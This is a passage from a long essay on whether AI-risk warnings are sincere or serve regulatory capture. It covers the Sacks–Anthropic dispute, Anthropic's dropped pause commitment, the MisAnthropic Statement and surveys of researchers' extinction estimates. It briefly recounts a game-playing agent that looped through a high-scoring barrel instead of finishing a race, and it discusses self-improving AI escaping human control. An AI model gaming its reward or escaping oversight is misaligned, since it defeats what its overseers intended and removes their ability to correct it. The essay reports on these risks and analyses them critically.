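Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle suggested looking for the bootlegger in the details of a rule. A bootlegger would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it. In 1977 Congress required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers, even if the plant burned clean coal. That removed much of the advantage of the western states' clean coal. Companies that mined dirty coal in the east were delighted, and most environmental groups celebrated too. Yandle's warning signs include rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result, and rules that are stricter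 for new firms than for existing ones.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He cast people who fear existential risk as the Baptists, and wrote that if you "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money in a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected from startups and open-source competitors. He wrote that bootleggers win even when the Baptists are right, and he expected the same to happen with AI. His example was the big banks, which kept growing after the 2008 financial crisis even though Congress had passed a law to rein them in.

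That is a fair use of Yandle, but Andreessen also wrote that anyone who receives a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. By that standard, anyone who studies the dangers of AI for a living is a suspect. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated the essay, found that one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence led to a Stanford project whose researchers had studied both the benefits and the dangers of AI and had found many benefits. Andreessen invested in technology companies and sat on Meta's board, so he would also be a suspect by his own standard. When he repeated the argument on a podcast the following month, his firm declined to name the "big companies" he had in mind (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate*).

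Yandle himself was more careful when he wrote about AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. In May 2023 Sam Altman had asked the Senate for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for powerful AI systems. Yandle compared this to Elizabeth I's practice of granting printing rights to a favoured member of the printers' guild, and he thought OpenAI could profit by helping to set the standards for everyone else. He wrote only that Altman's appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?", and his theory doesn't depend on Altman's motives.

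The comparison with alcohol is loose in one respect, because a Sunday closing law doesn't restrict a bootlegger, who is already breaking the law, whereas OpenAI would have to obey the licensing rules that Altman asked for. OpenAI would gain only if those rules hurt its competitors more.

### How safety rules could favour the largest companies

A large AI company could easily have purely selfish reasons to support a law that costs it money, because many compliance costs don't grow with the size of the company. Suppose that testing, lawyers and paperwork cost any developer $4 million a year. That is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 20 per cent for a startup with $20 million. The large company comes out ahead if the startup's failure adds more than $4 million a year to its profits.

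*Anthropic Armageddon*, a 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes this argument against Dario Amodei's proposal to let the federal government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. It objects that only companies as rich as Anthropic could afford the testing. The piece sets Amodei's motives aside, which makes its case stronger, because the objection needs an answer even if he is sincere.

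Besides adding expense, licensing causes delay and gives officials discretion. A company whose models are already on sale keeps earning while a newcomer waits for approval. The established company is also likely to employ people who know the officials and can advise them on what a safe model looks like. Andreessen predicted on the podcast that AI companies would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" and would have to hire many people from government.

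The accelerationists' best argument may be about open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can download, modify and run them. A free model that is nearly as good as Anthropic's limits what Anthropic can charge. In July 2026 David Sacks objected to calls to treat Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his reply that American companies build on these models too. The coding company Cursor and Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines had both further trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on their own data. Sacks said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition".

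Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made a similar charge on X in October 2023, accusing Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He warned that if their campaign of fear succeeded, a handful of companies would end up controlling AI, which he considered the real catastrophe. He thinks fears of extinction are misguided, but his point about control should trouble people who have those fears, since a few companies with no competitors might be careless with a dangerous technology or abuse it. Meta was giving away its own models at the time and stood to lose from limits on them.

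Safety researchers want limits on some open models for a reason unrelated to price. A developer can't recall weights it has published, and users can strip out the safeguards. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, keeping its weights private would protect both the public and Anthropic's sales, so the benefit to Anthropic is weak evidence about whether the limit is a good idea. That depends on how dangerous the model is and whether the limit applies only to models that dangerous.

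Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, answered the argument about compliance costs with a quip from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a sandwich shop in San Francisco faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn granted that big restaurant chains find the rules easier to follow, but said that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants and that diners are better off with food safety laws. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is less reassuring about AI, because very few companies can afford to train a frontier model and losing one or two would matter more than losing a few cafés.

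### Clark, Sacks and Amodei

The best-known quarrel over capture began with a speech that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave at a conference in Berkeley and published in his newsletter on October 13, 2025. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but people who look closely at AI, he said, find "a real and mysterious creature". He recalled a program that he and Amodei had written about at OpenAI in 2016. It had been trained to play a boat-racing game, but instead of finishing the race, it learned to circle forever through the same high-scoring barrel, setting the boat on fire each time. Clark saw no real difference between that boat and a language model that pursues a badly specified goal.

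Clark's policy proposals were mild by comparison. He urged the public to force AI companies to publish what they know about jobs, mental health, child safety and misbehaving models, but he didn't ask for licences or limits on open models. Disclosure is one of the cheaper duties a law can impose, so the speech is weak evidence of a plan to overburden startups with compliance work. A suspicious reader could point to his remark that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things".

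Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X the next day, accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects, that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry, and that AI should carry labels similar to those on food and medicine.

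Reporters who had watched Clark speak or covered Anthropic defended his sincerity. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on long experience of "weighing corporate BS" and judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". A reporter who had been in the audience wrote in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that the speech felt genuine, and added that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't make an enemy of the federal government. These are good replies to the accusation of "fear-mongering", but they don't answer the charge of capture. A sincere company can still support a law that shuts out its rivals, and its sincerity may make it more persuasive.

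A week into the dispute, Sacks changed the accusation. When Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys", Sacks replied that the real issue was the company's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Pushing regulation for political reasons would make Anthropic one of Yandle's Baptists, rather than a bootlegger that wants regulation to crush startups. Anthropic could be both, but evidence of one motive isn't evidence of the other.

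Amodei replied on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He said that the California transparency law Anthropic had supported exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He also wrote that harming startups would make no sense, because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. The exemption is the better argument, because Sacks's complaint is partly about startups that might build their own models, and a company that wants startups as customers may not want them as competitors.

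The argument resumed in August 2026 on All-In, the podcast Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said he had heard from several people that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks, who had repeated the capture charge on the show, pointed out that Amodei hadn't denied Baker's claim himself.

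Amodei did answer the general question in a long post, which the newsletter The Code reproduced. He wrote that people who equate regulation with concentrated power underrate how much fair institutions can spread power out. He compared such institutions to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He also conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing hardware. He thought open models help only partly, since their users need the hardware too.

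Sacks replied that any regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and an advantage for China, which he said would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn noted that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's. Sacks then described the disagreement without appealing to anyone's motives. He said Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Amodei's critics think it is "too powerful to centralize". Honest people could hold either view, but anyone who holds the second accepts that the technology is very powerful, and so can't dismiss every claim about its power as marketing. A month later, Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He could consistently believe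 that AI is powerful and that people overestimate the harm it will do, but he would need an argument about harm, which the theory of capture doesn't provide.

### Money behind the accusers and the accused

Sacks's critics have long applied his argument to him. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* noted that he had made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. 404 Media conceded that many critics of the industry would agree with him about Clark's speech, but considered the complaint less convincing from Sacks and Elon Musk, who had found a better way to influence regulation by working for the president.

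Stigler's theory supports at least part of this reply. It treats the state as a resource for any industry that can influence it, and investors in AI companies may gain as much when the government blocks rules as large developers do when it writes them. Trump officials have pressed Republican legislators in two states to weaken or abandon AI safety bills, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) described the alliance between the president's movement and Silicon Valley as a durable marriage of convenience.

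In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to trace how the industry's side spreads the accusation. Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that scrutinises AI companies, so he is also a party to the dispute. He studied the attacks on safety advocates that followed the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Using keyword searches and AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts that had promoted the attacks, and sorted the posts into nine lines of argument. These included linking safety advocates to the "woke left" and claiming that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine spiked just after the resignation.

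Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the All-In podcast, Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups such as Leading the Future, some of which Andreessen Horowitz funds. Johnston concluded that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

Johnston's evidence shows that people with a stake in the industry posted heavily. It is weaker evidence that they coordinated, or that the backlash would have been much smaller without them. He selected accounts because they had pushed the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of all such criticism came from insiders. Opponents of regulation would also have posted more that week without any prompting, because so many people were discussing the subject. Johnston also found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left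 who dismiss safety fears as company hype. Evidence of payments or shared instructions, or a comparison with the safety advocates' own accounts, would tell us more.

The industry's side is spending large sums. A former venture capital partner wrote in The New York Times' *I was a V.C. Partner. We Can’t Let Silicon Valley Buy Democracy* that a handful of billionaires were spending a combined nine figures, apparently to stop debate about regulation from developing. But Johnston acknowledges that many safety groups are well funded too. Two of their best-known donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, invested in Anthropic in 2021. An accelerationist can link donors, advocates and a company that might profit about as easily as Johnston did.

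Neither diagram shows whether a licensing law would shut out startups, or whether AI could kill everyone. But shared funding does affect how much weight to give to repetition. If fifty accounts with the same backers call safety advocacy a capture scheme, the last forty-nine add little to the first. The same is true of ten safety groups that depend on one donor and issue the same warning, unless some of them have examined the evidence themselves.

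## AI companies and safety researchers accusing AI companies

Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and didn't trust them with such powerful technology. Some added that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had also fallen out personally.

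AI lab employees and AI safety researchers know more than most critics about how companies build and test models, but many of them work for a competitor of the company they accuse.

### Grok, Mythos and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 without publishing a report on its safety tests. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek usually publish one (Futurism, *Ring The Alarm*). He also objected to Grok's AI companions, which he thought would worsen the emotional dependence some people already have on chatbots. Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and a break with the industry's best practices.

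Both men worked for companies that compete with xAI, but anyone could check that the report hadn't been published. The best answer came from Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety and also ran the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. He said that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, the company had been secretive rather than careless, but outsiders couldn't tell which without seeing the results.

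The accusers' employers had lapses of their own. OpenAI had published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model, and Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came months late, according to All Global News' *OpenAI & Anthropic Researchers Criticize XAI Safety Culture*. Marks conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had problems with how they released models. The best practices he appealed to were less strict than the phrase suggests, though that doesn't excuse xAI, which had published nothing about its newest model.

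Altman's attack on Anthropic in April 2026 is harder to check. He called the company's warnings about Claude Mythos "fear-based marketing" and said such marketing was probably the most effective way to justify leaving AI in the hands of a few supposedly trustworthy people. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him comparing Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million, but "only if we pick you as a customer".

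Altman's accusation is partly accurate, since Anthropic did choose who could use the model. The price is misleading, because the $100 million in Anthropic's terms was a limit on free usage credits. Neowin objected that outsiders couldn't independently verify the flaws Mythos had found. That was a fair objection about the unpatched flaws, but the AI Security Institute had already tested the model's hacking skills. Altman offered a theory of why Anthropic was talking about the flaws, but he didn't say that they were imaginary or that the institute was wrong.

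Altman had an obvious interest in the theory because his company sold competing models. On April 14, Fortune reported that OpenAI's revenue chief had accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue projections. Altman had also done much of what he was now criticising, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 and when he asked the Senate for a licensing agency. He may know from experience how well such warnings work, but any argument that they prove Anthropic's bad faith would apply equally to him.

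Amodei made a similar accusation against Altman in the spring of 2026, when he reportedly described OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon as safety theatre. Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon had broken down over limits on how the military could use Claude, so Amodei was criticising a competitor for accepting work that his company had lost. OpenAI maintained that its agreement did limit surveillance and autonomous weapons. The contract's wording could settle much of this, because those limits give the public extra protection only if they stop the Pentagon from doing something the law allows. If they do, the Pentagon made a real concession and Amodei was wrong about the agreement.

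### Whether rivals make good witnesses

A competitor's expertise helps with only some of these questions. Barak and Marks knew what a laboratory normally tests before a release and how much work it takes to write up the results, so they could tell that xAI had left out something routine. Altman's technical knowledge doesn't help him know what Amodei is thinking. He worked with Amodei for years, which might make his judgment more credible if they had parted on better terms.

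Commercial interest also affects which faults the public hears about. A company will readily publicise a rival's missing safety report, and if every company does this, most individual lapses will come out. But no company has much reason to publicise a fault it shares with its rivals. An outside group, the Future of Life Institute, reported in its summer 2025 safety index that no major AI company was adequately addressing the risks of advanced models, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had become more transparent.

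Employees who speak against their employer's interest are often better witnesses than rivals. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, two of his former colleagues, Marks and Evan Hubinger, publicly backed parts of his account. Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that he and others really do believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and isn't clearly on track to get one, according to Fortune (2026).

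This is hard to explain as marketing. A company might attract customers by warning that its product is dangerously powerful, but it is strange to tell investors, two months before selling them shares, that you don't know how to control the product's successors. Anthropic's official response was more conventional. A spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

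Amodei was also more guarded than Hubinger. That month, the journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares, who wrote about the exchange as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for longer than most. He says Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon hadn't mainly been worried about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost at once. Amodei came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

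Soares tells the story to show that Anthropic's public statements are evasive, and it supports that claim. It is also evidence against the theory that Anthropic uses the risk of extinction as advertising. If the theory were true, Amodei would have had good reason to stress the danger in a television interview shortly before a share sale, but he played it down.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include commitments to pause if the company couldn't make its models safe enough, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped those commitments in February 2026.

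Anthropic's reason was that a company that paused alone would "simply fall behind other developers" and do little to reduce the overall risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. The newsletter argues that this reasoning leads to a vicious cycle. Looser commitments let companies develop AI faster, which puts more pressure on everyone to loosen them again.

The company's argument is plausible. If Anthropic stopped and three other companies carried on, the world would still get the dangerous technology, perhaps a few months later, and from people who worry less about it. A pause would help only if it slowed the others down, for example by persuading governments to act or by depriving competitors of ideas to copy. Anthropic may reasonably have judged that a pause wouldn't slow them down.

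But Anthropic had competitors when it made the promise. A commitment to stop alone is valuable precisely when other companies won't stop. If Anthropic was willing to pause only alongside its rivals, it could have said so from the start. Either it hadn't thought the promise through, or keeping it had come to seem a much bigger sacrifice.

The second explanation is easy to believe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in the month it changed the policy. By the end of May, investors valued it at $965 billion. The timing doesn't show that investors asked for the change, and the article doesn't allege that anyone lied. It argues that the reasoning was sound, but that the safest commitment in the industry didn't last once it became a disadvantage.

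That conclusion is more worrying than fraud would be, because replacing dishonest executives wouldn't help. It also makes it hard to say whether the promise was safety-washing. Anthropic's founders may well have meant the promise when they made it, but it won them trust for as long as it lasted and, as far as outsiders know, never required them to pause. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the promise has a legitimate grievance even if the founders were sincere.

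Critics interpreted the change according to what they already thought of the policy. In comments that the AI Now Institute posted, Heidy Khlaaf said the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. She concluded that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer suited it, and called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business." The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, treated the lost promise as a protection worth having.

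In September, Anthropic answered Coxon partly by citing its Responsible Scaling Policy. City AM described the policy as setting out when the company would slow development or strengthen its safeguards, but citing it would have been a much stronger answer before February.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a first share sale, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published an attack on the company that it had organised, with signatories from almost every side of the debate.

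*The MisAnthropic Statement* is three sentences long. It first complains that Anthropic warns of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, while racing to achieve it first. It then accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suited it. It ends by declaring that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and calling on readers to reject its attempt to amass power "in the name of the greater good". A short preamble acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but says that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company.

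The first signatories included Nobel laureates, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the psychologist Steven Pinker and a former prime minister of Nepal. By November 24, more than 1,000 people had signed. Hendrycks, whose organisation had also run the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, said members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but recognise the danger of a company that mistakes its own dominance for the greater good. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists three charges from the centre's announcement.

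The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while telling investors it is one of the company's main advantages. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, put this most harshly. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he accuses the company of being two-faced, warning the public of extinction while boasting to investors in private.

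The institute has good evidence that Anthropic is doing what it warns about. In a leaked 2023 presentation, Anthropic promised investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", the same year it publicly warned about using advanced AI for AI research. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all", but the company had said earlier that year that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has since found evidence that this has nearly doubled Anthropic's rate of progress.

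Tegmark's contrast between public and private is weaker, because Anthropic disclosed the danger to potential investors in a public document, its share prospectus. The prospectus has more than 90 pages of risks, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. It also includes a warning that the company's safety views could provoke a "political backlash", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. These warnings are weak evidence of conscience, though, because lawyers fill prospectuses with every risk they can think of so that shareholders can't sue later.

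Critics also use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Constantin defines it as AI systems doing the work of building better ones, and Anthropic is doing some of that. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, most fears AI that improves itself autonomously, because people might lose the ability to monitor or control it. The institute says a "recursive loop is in full swing" because Claude writes more than 90 per cent of its own code. But a model that writes code while engineers decide what to build and review the result isn't yet autonomous in Aguirre's sense, even if it speeds up their work a lot.

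Anthropic's policy still defines a point at which AI has "dramatically" accelerated progress. In its prospectus in October, the company said it might reach that point imminently. In an amended version on November 10, it said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Skeptics can now watch what Anthropic does differently, which may help them judge whether it acts on its warnings.

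The centre's second charge, that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to pause, is correct. The word "quietly" in the statement is less fair, because CNN reported the change within days and Khlaaf complained that Anthropic had made a show of it. The accuracy of the third charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, depends on the texts of those bills.

Anthropic's defence is that it wants to start a "race to the top". A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic has tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that companies will compete on safety. The spokesperson didn't explain how that fits with dropping a safety commitment because competitors hadn't made the same one.

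### Why people who disagree could sign it

Five of the signatories show how little people had to agree on to sign the statement. Soares and Tegmark published their reasons, but for the other three, the last column of the table is inferred from positions they had already taken.

| Signatory | View of AI | What the statement offers them |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Superintelligence would probably kill everyone, so nobody should build it yet | Anthropic is racing to build what it says could escape control |
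| Max Tegmark, Future of Life Institute | Self-improving AI would escape control, and the law should stop it | Anthropic warns the public and courts investors with the same technology |
| Rumman Chowdhury, Humane Intelligence | Outsiders should test AI for the harm it does people now | Anthropic uses safety as a brand and weakens its own pledges |
| Gary Marcus, New York University | Companies exaggerate what language models can do, and governments should regulate them | Anthropic uses its reputation to court investors |
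| Guillaume Verdon, Extropic | People should build AI as fast as possible, and no small group should control it | Anthropic lobbies for regulation that serves itself and tries to amass power |

Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, wants the opposite of what Soares wants from Anthropic. If the company stopped its research, Soares would be delighted, while an accelerationist would think it had thrown away a great deal of progress for nothing. They also disagree about February's policy change, because an accelerationist should be glad that Anthropic no longer promises to pause. Verdon can therefore criticize the company for breaking its word, but hardly for giving up something valuable.

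Soares and Marcus disagree about the facts. Marcus thought the alarm over Mythos was overblown, while Soares thinks AI companies understate the danger of what they are building. They can't both be right about Anthropic's warnings on the same model.

The statement is worded to avoid these disagreements. It says that Anthropic "warns" that self-improving AI could escape human control, so signatories don't have to believe the warning. It objects to "self-serving regulation", which Verdon can take to mean too much regulation and Tegmark too little. The institute's announcement quotes a line about the need to "curb Anthropic's political influence", which isn't in the published text and probably comes from an earlier draft.

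Marcus, Verdon, Soares and Anthropic's admirers can all agree on some of the charges, because these don't depend on anyone's premises. Anthropic promised to pause on its own and then withdrew the promise. It uses AI to build AI, a practice it warns about. It also uses its reputation for safety to sell itself. On the day of the listing, its president, Daniela Amodei, told the audience at the Nasdaq that its "safety-first" culture set it apart from other technology companies.

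The word "reckless" is different, because research is reckless only if it is dangerous. The phrase "not a safe AI company" is also different, and could mean either that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors or only that it is as dangerous as they are. A thousand signatures are good evidence that many people distrust Anthropic, but not that they all distrust it for the same reason.

Some of the signatories compete with Anthropic or could gain from its difficulties. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Verdon and George Hotz also run technology companies. But most of the early signatories are academics, writers and campaigners with no competing product, so commercial interest explains much less here than in Altman's case.

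### The most careful company in a dangerous race

Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI and also signed the statement, explicitly accuses Anthropic of safety-washing. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she says people often ask why she attacks Anthropic when other AI companies are worse. She answers that Anthropic does the same harm as the others and a further harm of its own, by popularising the idea that someone can build superintelligence safely "as long as it's by them". Her argument could hold even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere.

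Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." Even the most careful company in the industry could fit that description, because the risk also depends on how likely it is to build superintelligence first. Suppose that Anthropic has a 50 per cent chance of building it first and a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it if it does, while a sloppier rival has a 10 per cent chance of building it first and a 30 per cent chance of then losing control. Anthropic contributes a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and its rival 3 per cent, although Anthropic is only a third as likely to lose control of a superintelligence it builds. These numbers are invented, but they show how the researchers' view and Anthropic's boast about its safeguards could both be true.

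In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with bold stands, some of them costly, and a relatively strong safety culture, but he considers that culture inadequate. He thinks a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". Anthropic is a good company to have in front if careful engineering by people who worry about the dangers can make superintelligence safe, but if the problem is harder than that, their care won't be enough.

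Soares argues that anyone who builds a dangerous technology because they expect to do it more safely than others must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that force that choice on them. He doesn't claim to know whether building it for that reason can be moral. His standard is demanding, but it uses Anthropic's own beliefs and doesn't require anyone to guess the company's motives. By that standard, Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown counts in the company's favour, and his evasive answer to Cooper counts against it.

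Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes a letter asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, and presents it as a sign that rival labs increasingly share Anthropic's main fear. If so, the excuse that nobody else will slow down is weaker for all of them. Aguirre demands that Anthropic immediately stop its work on self-improving AI and push for a law that makes its competitors do the same. Anthropic has asked for a joint slowdown but hasn't agreed to stop before the others do.

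## The case that most of these accusations are false

In October 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, said the dispute was easy to settle. He called the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture all "clearly false", for three reasons: experts without ties to the big AI companies are just as worried as those with them, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and the plots, if real, "would be incredibly dumb". Alexander belongs to the AI safety community, so he is defending allies, but most of his evidence consists of surveys and dated documents, which readers can judge without trusting him.

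### Whether outsiders worry as much

Alexander's main evidence is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues. By his account, it covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72 per cent wanted safety research given higher priority.

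Grace's team asks nearly identical questions each time, and its 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, shows how reliable such figures are. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The share depended on whether the question asked about AI advances in general, people's inability to control advanced AI, or the next 100 years only. Alexander doesn't say which version produced his "over half". The general version had a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, so a minority with high estimates accounts for much of the average.

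Only about 15 per cent of the researchers Grace's team contacted in 2023 took part, and worried people may have been keener to reply. Such self-selection can affect survey results a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject an adapted version of the general question, and the median answer was about 50 per cent.

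AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey gives good reasons to think the bias was much smaller there. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team paid people to take part. Respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5 per cent, and fear of extinction is unlikely to have drawn them to the questionnaire. Some critics of extinction talk may still have stayed away. Of a dozen people who explained why they declined the 2024 survey, two objected to the consequences they expected from such research, including attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

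Alexander's argument holds even if the replies are quite biased. If every researcher who ignored the 2023 invitation thought the risk was negligible, the replies would still imply that at least one in twenty of those contacted put it at 10 per cent or more. Accusing everyone who held that view of promoting a product would therefore mean accusing many people who don't sell it.

The meaning of their answers is less certain. Grace says it is unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind. The respondents' forecasts are also inconsistent. Together, they gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although the two are nearly the same thing. In another study, people's estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of almost a million when researchers gave them examples of unlikely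 events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that she knows of only one such result. The survey is good evidence that many researchers outside the companies take the risk seriously, though it gives little reason to put the risk at 5 per cent rather than 1 or 20.

The survey has itself faced a suspicion similar to the one Alexander uses it to counter. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the questions were framed and the survey's links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI with nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity. AI Impacts answers that half of the respondents were considering everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. It also says that funding for such work is easy to find without having to please anyone.

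Many of the researchers are hopeful as well as worried. In 2023, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers* reported that 15.6 per cent wanted much faster progress, three times the share who wanted much slower progress. Opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The 72 per cent who want more safety research are weaker evidence of alarm, since academics seldom ask for less research and someone who worries only about bias could want more safety research too.

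Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" goes further than this evidence. In 2023 the medians for industry and academia were both at least 5 per cent, but one could still have been higher than the other. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the frontier-company staff were. Even so, 20 of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

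If AI company staff worry more about AI risk than academics do, that wouldn't prove that the companies exaggerate. Worried people may seek jobs at a company like Anthropic, and its staff may know more about what is coming. Academics may also know less about the arguments, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

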